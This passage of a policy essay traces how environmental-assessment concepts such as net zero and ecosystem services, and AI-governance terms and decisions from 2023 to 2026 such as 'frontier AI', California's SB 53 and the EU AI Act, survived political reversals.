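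On this record, net zero has lasted better than the measures meant to achieve it. It is easier to maintain because a minister can support a 2050 target today without having to do much, whereas a ban on petrol cars starting in 2030 affects manufacturers years in advance. No country with a 2050 target can miss it for another quarter of a century, so politicians can keep using the term while delaying emissions cuts. Net zero has also come under direct attack. In October 2025 Britain's Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which contains both the net-zero target and the five-year carbon budgets. Most Conservative MPs had supported the act in 2008.

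### Ecosystem services and its rival

Researchers proposed the terms "nature's services" in 1977 and "ecosystem services" in 1983, according to *A theoretical rethinking of ecosystem services from the perspective of social-ecological system*. Neither term came with an explicit definition. Two publications supplied definitions in 1997. In 2005 the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a UN-backed project with more than 1,300 experts, brought the term "ecosystem services" to a wide audience. It defined these services as the benefits people obtain from ecosystems and sorted them into provisioning services such as food, regulating services such as flood control, cultural services such as recreation, and supporting services such as soil formation.

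Governments soon began to set goals in these terms. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on twenty targets for 2020, including one to protect and restore ecosystems that provide essential services. In 2012 governments set up the biodiversity panel IPBES, whose last two letters stand for "ecosystem services". The Conversation's *How can we communicate all that nature does for us* describes IPBES as partly a response to the concept's success, which had by then led to degree courses, textbooks and journals.

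IPBES began to move away from the term "ecosystem services" almost at once. *A Rosetta Stone for Nature's Benefits to People* (Díaz, Demissew et al., 2015) presented a framework meant to help people from different disciplines and cultures, including indigenous peoples, understand each other. In January 2018, Sandra Díaz and colleagues proposed the term "nature's contributions to people" in *Science*. Anne Larigauderie, head of the IPBES secretariat and a co-author of the paper, called it "an important evolution of and complement to" ecosystem services in an announcement by the German research centre iDiv (2018).

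*Spatiotemporal drivers of Nature's contributions to people* defines the new term as all the beneficial and detrimental contributions of living nature to people's quality of life, divided into 18 categories in three partly overlapping groups. The term therefore includes harms such as the spread of malaria by mosquitoes, which hardly anyone would call a service. According to the Ecosystem Services Partnership's overview of the dispute, Díaz and her co-authors also argued that the new concept left more room for the humanities and for indigenous and local knowledge.

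Many researchers who had built careers on the term "ecosystem services" disagreed. In his editorial *Five reasons why the Science publication "Assessing nature's contributions to people"* (2018), Leon Braat, the editor of the journal *Ecosystem Services*, explained why the journal would have rejected the paper. Maes, Burkhard and Geneletti (2018) used their title, *Ecosystem services are inclusive and deliver multiple values*, to deny that the older concept was as narrow as its critics claimed. De Groot, Costanza and colleagues pointed to thousands of local studies in which the concept of ecosystem services had helped people manage land better, and suggested using both terms. They also argued that the two were synonyms and that a new term would confuse policymakers.

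The argument that the two terms are synonyms has some force, because a "contribution to people", though it sounds less commercial than a "service", still describes nature by what it does for humans. But if the terms meant exactly the same thing, the malaria mosquito would have to count as a service as well as a contribution. By September 2018 the debate had reached the letters pages of *Nature*, and IPBES's *Correspondence in "Nature" about Ecosystem Services and Nature's Contributions to People* (2018) lists letters from both de Groot and Robert Watson, who chaired IPBES. Watson had earlier co-chaired the board of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, so he had helped lead the bodies behind both terms.

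Neither concept replaced the other. *Why nature matters*, a review for IPBES, refers to "nature's contributions to people, including ecosystem services", which makes the older concept part of the newer one. Governments adopted much the same compromise in the biodiversity targets they agreed on in Montreal in December 2022. Target 11 commits them to restore and enhance "nature's contributions to people, including ecosystem functions and services". They had not fully met any of the twenty targets set in 2010 for 2020, but they kept vocabulary from that set in the new one.

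Official statisticians have mostly kept the older term, "ecosystem services". In March 2021 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a standard for ecosystem accounting, under which countries record the extent and condition of their ecosystems and the services those ecosystems supply. The EU made such accounts compulsory for its members in 2024. Changing the term now would mean revising manuals, data series and perhaps a law, for little practical gain.

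### Limits that faded

Climate assessments have also produced concepts that few officials would now recognise. A 1985 assessment from a meeting in Villach, Austria, changed the politics of climate change after earlier ones had failed to. Clark and colleagues report that its content and the political context were among the reasons. International organisations then set up an advisory group, which proposed several limits in 1990. One was a maximum warming of 2°C, with a lower and safer limit of 1°C. Another was a maximum rate of 0.1°C per decade, because ecosystems may be unable to adapt to rapid warming even if the total is small.

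The EU adopted the 2°C limit in 1996, and the Paris Agreement included it in 2015. The proposed limit on the rate of warming, 0.1°C per decade, now appears mainly in histories of climate policy, although the reasoning behind it is still sound. The world has since warmed by about 0.2°C per decade, so governments that adopted the rate limit would have been admitting failure from the start. A limit on total warming is also easier to convert into a carbon budget than a limit on the rate.

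Stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations is a related concept that has faded despite having the strongest legal position of all. The objective of the 1992 UN climate convention is to stabilise these concentrations in the atmosphere at a safe level, and for about two decades people discussed climate goals in those terms. EU environment ministers named 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 1996. The IPCC still grouped its scenarios by concentration in 2014, but by 2022 it grouped them by warming. The convention's objective remains in force, but governments now set their goals in degrees of warming and net emissions.

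### The trouble with studying survivors

Scholars study critical loads, net zero and ecosystem services because these concepts lasted. Researchers have produced well over a hundred global environmental assessments since the 1970s, but nobody has written the history of most of the terms those assessments introduced. Studies of assessments have the same selection problem. The National Academies' *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) selected its global cases because they were the "largest and best known".

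Not every well-known assessment in that selection was successful. The selection included the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995, a volume of more than a thousand pages that governments had not asked for and largely ignored. Clark and colleagues also set out to compare assessments that seemed influential with others that didn't. One of their cases was India, where global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less influence than in developed countries. But they chose assessments rather than concepts, and they describe their aim as exploring propositions, not testing hypotheses.

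Concepts can also seem durable simply because many laws share them. Suppose 20 countries each pass a law based on the same concept, and each law has a 5% chance of repeal every year. After ten years, each law has about a 60% chance of still being in force. If repeals are independent, the chance that all 20 laws are gone is less than one in 80 million. The concept will almost certainly outlast the average law, even if ideas are not inherently durable, because it survives as long as any one of the laws does.

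Repeals are not really independent, since governments copy each other and react to the same events. Still, comparing how long concepts and decisions last is fair only if both have to pass a similar test. A fairer test would be whether a concept survives inside the government that reversed the decision. By that standard, the Dutch nitrogen ruling and Britain's delayed car ban support the hypothesis. Biden's order on federal operations does not, because the executive branch dropped the concept along with the decision.

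An even better test would be to list every concept an assessment introduced and every decision based on it, then follow both from the beginning. Nobody seems to have done this for the main environmental assessments.

### What seems to help a concept survive

With so few cases, it is difficult to separate the causes of survival, but the concepts that faded rule out some simple answers.

| Concept | Place in law | Routine that uses it | Treatment in later assessments |
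|---|---|---|---|
| Critical loads | Air pollution protocols; Dutch law | Setting emission limits and protecting land | Kept |
| Global carbon budget | None in the Paris Agreement | Comparing national plans with a warming limit | Kept and recalculated |
| Net zero | National and EU laws | Greenhouse gas accounts | Kept |
| Ecosystem services | Biodiversity targets; EU accounting law | Ecosystem accounts | Placed under a broader term |
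| Maximum rate of warming | None | None | Mostly dropped |
| Stable concentration | UN climate convention | Few | Replaced by warming as the main way to group scenarios |

Being written into law helps a concept last, but the words can stay in law after they stop guiding anyone, as happened with stable concentrations. Stable concentrations and the rate of warming both lost their role in policy even though scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958 and can calculate the rate of warming at any time. Both concepts lacked a routine in which somebody has to compare the measurement with a limit and act on the result. Officials who work with critical loads have such a routine, as do the statisticians who compile ecosystem accounts.

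Repeating an assessment can reinforce a concept or displace it. With each new IPCC report, the authors can recalculate the carbon budget and remind governments of it, but they can also choose a different concept, as they did with scenarios. IPBES used its position to replace a term that was already successful. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment never had a second edition, but its main concept lasted because other institutions had adopted it.

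The way people produce an assessment may partly explain whether its concepts last. Clark and colleagues found that an assessment's influence usually depended less on the report itself than on contacts between scientists, officials and others before and after it came out. They concluded that users have to see an assessment as relevant to their decisions, scientifically credible and fair to the people concerned, and that efforts to improve one of these qualities often harm another. IPBES had good reasons to seek a term that indigenous peoples would find fairer, but the change made its work less relevant to officials who were already compiling accounts of ecosystem services. Critical loads had an advantage because scientists and negotiators worked under the same treaty for years and could adapt the concept to the choices that governments faced.

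Institutions also favour concepts that resemble what they already do. Net zero fitted the emissions inventories that countries were compiling under the climate convention, and ecosystem services fitted national accounts, where statisticians already recorded other kinds of services. Critics of the term "ecosystem services" dislike that it makes nature sound like a supplier, but that is probably one of the reasons finance ministries found it easy to use.

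## Which AI terms and which AI decisions have lasted since 2023

AI policy has also had some reversals. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI, California's governor vetoed a safety bill, and the EU postponed a large part of the AI Act. Each case lets us check whether the concepts behind the measure stayed in use, especially within the government that reversed course.

In this section, a term is "kept" if officials still use it in much the same sense, "changed" if its meaning or contents have shifted, and "dropped" if it no longer appears where it was most prominent.

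| Term | Starting point | Role of the assessments | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI safety" | Older than 2023; the name of the Bletchley summit | Repeated it | Dropped from the names of summits and national institutes; kept in the Safety Report's title and a New York law |
| "Frontier AI" | July 2023 | Repeated it | Kept in American state law and federal policy |
| "General-purpose AI" | EU drafts of November 2021 | Repeated it and helped to spread it | Kept |
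| Three-part split of risks | May 2024 | Introduced the combination | Changed: the same headings, with fewer risks under them |
| "Evidence dilemma" | January 2025 | Introduced it | Changed: often without the cost of acting early |

Both concepts that the Safety Report introduced are still in use, but they have been tested less than the older terms, which have been through a change of party in Washington and the start of enforcement in Brussels. No law depends on either concept, so no government has had a reason to get rid of them, and Bengio's team repeats them in each new edition.

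| Decision | Date | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | Dropped on 20 January 2025 |
| AI companies' commitments at Seoul | May 2024 | Kept on paper |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Dropped, though parts returned in SB 53 |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Applied from 2 August 2025 | Kept |
| California's SB 53 | Signed on 29 September 2025 | Kept |
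| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Due on 2 August 2026 | Changed: postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

One of the five terms and two of the six decisions have disappeared. This seems to weakly support the idea that terms last longer than decisions, but the numbers are far too small to tell. If each term had a 10% chance of disappearing in any year and each decision a 20% chance, we would expect to have lost about 1.4 terms and 2.9 decisions after three years. If both had a 15% chance, we would expect to have lost about 1.9 terms and 2.3 decisions. The actual losses are consistent with both assumptions. Some of the items are also less than three years old, and dividing up the AI Act differently would change the count, so the individual cases are more informative than the totals.

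### "Safety" in the names of summits and institutes

Britain called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit. The next one, in May 2024, left "safety" out of its name and was called the AI Seoul Summit, although its declaration still asked for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI. France then held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit a year later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a shift at these meetings from safety and governance to sovereignty, investment and adoption. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

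The Safety Report, by contrast, made "AI safety" more prominent in its title, which Bengio's team shortened to the *International AI Safety Report* just before the Paris summit. An assessment should have its best chance of keeping a word in official use at the meeting that receives it, but the hosts in Paris had already chosen another word.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the same month, keeping the initials. The minister responsible said the institute's work would stay the same, with a sharper focus on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

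CSIS uses "safety" for managing the risks of powerful models and "security" for protection against malicious use. By that distinction, a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous medical advice has a safety problem but no security problem. In the Safety Report's terms, an institute for security would cover malicious use and leave out most malfunctions. A year after Britain renamed its institute, the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, whose secretariat the institute helps to run, narrowed its scope, and malicious use then made up half of its sections on risk. Bengio gave other reasons for the change, and nobody has shown that the institute had a part in it. Still, a government's choice of words could affect an assessment as easily as an assessment could affect policy wording.

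State legislators were split on using the word "safety." New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, when the word was least popular in Washington. California's vetoed SB 1047 had "Safe and Secure Innovation" in its title, but its successor, SB 53, is called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

### Testing under three names

The American institute kept testing AI models after "safety" was removed from its name, and for a while it expanded this work. Before the renaming, it had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to examine their models. In 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before public release, CSIS reports. In June a House committee advanced a bill to give the renamed centre a legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*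 (2026).

The US centre for AI safety has since become much harder to observe. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular systems perform, and that in August members of Congress began asking why. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. Two former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

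The centre also has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The news agency still calls it "the US center for AI safety" in its headline, a year and a half after the government removed "safety" from the name. Journalists evidently find that the clearest description of its purpose.

Unpublished tests only partly help with the evidence dilemma. The administration may learn of a danger from them in time, but state legislators, other governments and the people who write the next Safety Report will not. Despite the centre's list of agreements, the 2023 policy of testing did not survive the change of president intact, because letting other people see the results was a large part of it.

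### What remained of Biden's executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), two days before the Bletchley summit. Among other things, it required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office and three days later signed a replacement (Federal Register, 2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the elimination of Biden's AI policies as an achievement.

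The compute threshold from the revoked executive order has lasted. SB 1047 used it, and SB 53 and RAISE use it now. CSIS reports that it was also a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, although they settled on a lower figure. The order has probably influenced legislation more clearly than either of the scientific assessments, partly because legislators can copy a number without accepting anything else in the document it came from.

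People may still disagree about which models the threshold covers. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, it is several orders of magnitude above current training runs, so no existing model would meet it. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 was tracking three models above the threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between the EU's threshold and the American one. Brookings therefore looks wrong. But companies seldom publish how much computation they used, so outsiders have to estimate which models such a law applies to.

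The federal government still uses the term "frontier" but has dropped the training-computation threshold that Biden set for it. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that invites companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as "frontier". The benchmark may be a better measure than training computation, which has become a poor guide to what a model can do. But nobody outside the government can check where the federal boundary lies, while the states have kept Biden's published threshold.

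Under Trump, federal officials reversed the decision but kept pre-release testing and the idea that the most capable models need separate treatment. They dropped compulsory reporting, the numerical threshold and the word "safety".

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, enacted |
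|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some adapted models | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Written safety plan | Required | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | Included |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
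| Outside audits | Required | Optional |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Left out |
| Duties for companies that rent out computing power | Included | Left out |
| Loss of control as a named risk | No | Yes |

Most of the vetoed bill's concepts were in force within about fifteen months. This supports the view that ideas outlast decisions, although the concepts returned partly because one senator persisted. The provisions on documentation and disclosure by companies came back, but those that would have let someone stop a model or made outsiders responsible for checking it did not. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

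Outside audits have had a less steady history. Legislators added them to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them from the final text. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also included them, but they were later removed. By the end of 2025, the idea appeared to have been dropped. Illinois then approved a bill, SB 315, that makes outside audits compulsory.

Loss of control is the one risk in SB 53 that was missing from SB 1047. The first full Safety Report, which treats it as one of the main malfunctions, came out between the two bills, as did the working group's report to Newsom, which cites the Safety Report. This timing is consistent with the Safety Report having influenced SB 53. But CSIS favors the explanation that these laws and the EU's Code of Practice are similar because they "evolved together" as the same companies, campaigners and academics took part in one process after another.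 Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, publicly supported SB 1047 and began work on the Code shortly after the veto. If CSIS is right, it makes little sense to ask whether legislators got loss of control from the report or from Bengio.

SB 53 may not last either. In June 2026, a bipartisan group in the House proposed a federal framework that could override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). If Congress passed it, SB 53 would move to the "dropped" row of the table. But CSIS notes that people drafting a possible federal bill are drawing on the core elements of the state laws, so parts of SB 53 could survive in federal law, much as parts of SB 1047 survived in SB 53.

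### Two timetables in Brussels

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are the oldest part of the law. They cover uses such as sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing loans. The duties for general-purpose models were added late in the negotiations, over the objections of France, Germany and Italy. The high-risk rules were nevertheless delayed first.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules. At first, the delay was to depend on whether technical standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Negotiators later replaced that condition with fixed dates. *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*, a Council statement on the EEAS website, gives these as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts or toys.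 Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* records that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

The duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them, also on schedule, on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's notice, explains that officials can now demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, which includes all the best-known developers.

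The difference has practical as well as political causes. The high-risk rules affect many employers, banks and schools, which would have needed standards that weren't finished. The general-purpose rules affect a few developers, most of them large, who had the Code of Practice to work from. Lawfare points out that enforcement could still be weak, citing a study that judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

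"General-purpose AI" is therefore written into law and has officials whose job is to apply it, two of the conditions that seemed to help environmental concepts survive. "High-risk AI system" has also survived. The EU postponed the duties attached to the category but left the category unchanged, and everyone involved kept using the term in their arguments. Companies that have waited sixteen months for the rules may also hope that they never take effect. The term's survival is consistent with the hypothesis, although a delay is a much milder reversal than a repeal.

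### From Seoul to the statute book

AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the number of signatories later reached twenty. They promised that before the Paris summit they would publish a plan for managing severe risks. They also promised to say what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

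The companies have a poor record of keeping these promises. CSIS cites a tracker by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that gave Anthropic a B minus and the other leading developers a C or worse. The commitments have worked badly as a way to control what companies do, but well as a template. CSIS compared them with six American state bills, the EU's Code and a proposal by Anthropic, and found four measures in all nine: a safety plan, publication of that plan, an assessment of risks and steps to reduce them. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into duties the state can enforce.

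The most demanding of the Seoul commitments, the promise to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks could not be kept below set thresholds, did not become law in California. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the plans they publish but lets them decide whether a plan ever requires them to hold back a model. Legislators were more willing to adopt the commitments' procedures than their limits on developers, as they had been with SB 1047.

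In September 2026 six companies signed a new voluntary accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's subjects. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023 and then signed at Seoul, so this was at least their third such pledge. According to the Associated Press, the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. Governments that are worried about AI but don't want to legislate still ask companies for voluntary pledges.

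### "Super intelligence" by decree

On 29 September 2026, the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), he suggested the name in a speech to the UN General Assembly and then let his social media followers choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and Trump signed the order a week after the speech. It cites no other consultation.

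Agencies obeyed the order at once. NIST, the standards agency, last edited its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. In November it asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Among people who test models, "uplift" is an established term for how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it. With "AI" in place of "SI", the title could date from 2024.

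The order replaced the term "AI" with "SI" but kept the existing definition. It defines SI as whatever American law already defines as AI, using a clause that also appears in Biden's 2023 order and Trump's January 2025 order. That statutory definition has now outlasted an order that relied on it and the term it was written to define. It may not last much longer, because the president's science adviser had until late November to draft a new definition for Congress.

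Others already use "super intelligence" (SI) differently from the order. In November, Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* explained why the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, was renaming its AI programme. Hammond uses SI to mean persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several ways, whereas AI includes spam filters. The order counts spam filters as super intelligence too. Researchers had long used the term for a mind that far surpasses people at almost everything, which is a stronger meaning than either. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, found experts who thought the official usage more aspirational than accurate.

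This episode is discouraging for anyone who hopes that careful assessments shape official language. Bengio's team carefully distinguished general-purpose AI from artificial general intelligence, but a presidential order now applies a still grander term to all AI, at least in federal documents. A civil servant who wanted to use the Safety Report's main term would presumably have to write "general-purpose SI". The order doesn't cover existing rules, contracts and grants, and a term that depends on one president's order is easy to remove, so whether it lasts will depend largely on the next president.

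### Events, capabilities and reports

Hammond says his think tank changed its name because the leading AI systems struggled with arithmetic in 2023 and now make important discoveries in mathematics in an afternoon. On this view, people change their language when the technology changes, and reports adopt the new language later.

The timing in 2026 mostly supports him, because a new model and a series of break-ins by AI agents prompted government action within four months that two full editions of the Safety Report had not. The second edition came out on 3 February with a long account of what AI could do in cyberattacks, and the Trump administration did not visibly react. In April, Anthropic released its Mythos model to a restricted group because it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The White House then considered making companies submit models for review, and Trump's economic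 adviser Kevin Hassett said models should be released only "after they've been proven safe". The June order made the review voluntary. Ten days later, CSIS reports, the government blocked foreigners' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the White House finalised its tests of models' hacking abilities in August, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems.

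The United States is a hard test of the reports' influence, though, because its government had largely stopped taking part in them. Advances in capabilities alone don't explain how policy language changed in 2025. OpenAI's o3 results appeared weeks before the Paris summit, and models improved throughout the year while governments were removing "safety" from the names of their institutions. The most obvious cause of that change was an American election, together with several governments' wish to attract investment.

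The 2026 revival also brought back concern about AI safety, but mostly without the word "safety". Apart from Hassett's remark, officials have used "security", "standards" and "super intelligence". The June order has "security" in its title, and neither of the institutes that dropped "safety" from their names has restored it. In Congress, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has proposed a framework for what SB 53 also calls "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

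An event can force a government to pay attention without determining how officials describe it. Officials could have described a model that finds thousands of software flaws as a safety problem, a security problem or an opportunity for defenders, and each description would have suggested a different agency to deal with it. The Trump administration used the terms it already preferred. The UN Panel analysed that summer's incident with OpenAI's agents using risk factors that closely match the Safety Report's, so its members had the categories ready before the incident. Bengio leads both bodies, so this shows how prepared language gets used more than how widely it spreads. A government with no settled view of its own would be a better place to look for the same effect, and most governments that receive the Panel's reports probably have no settled view.
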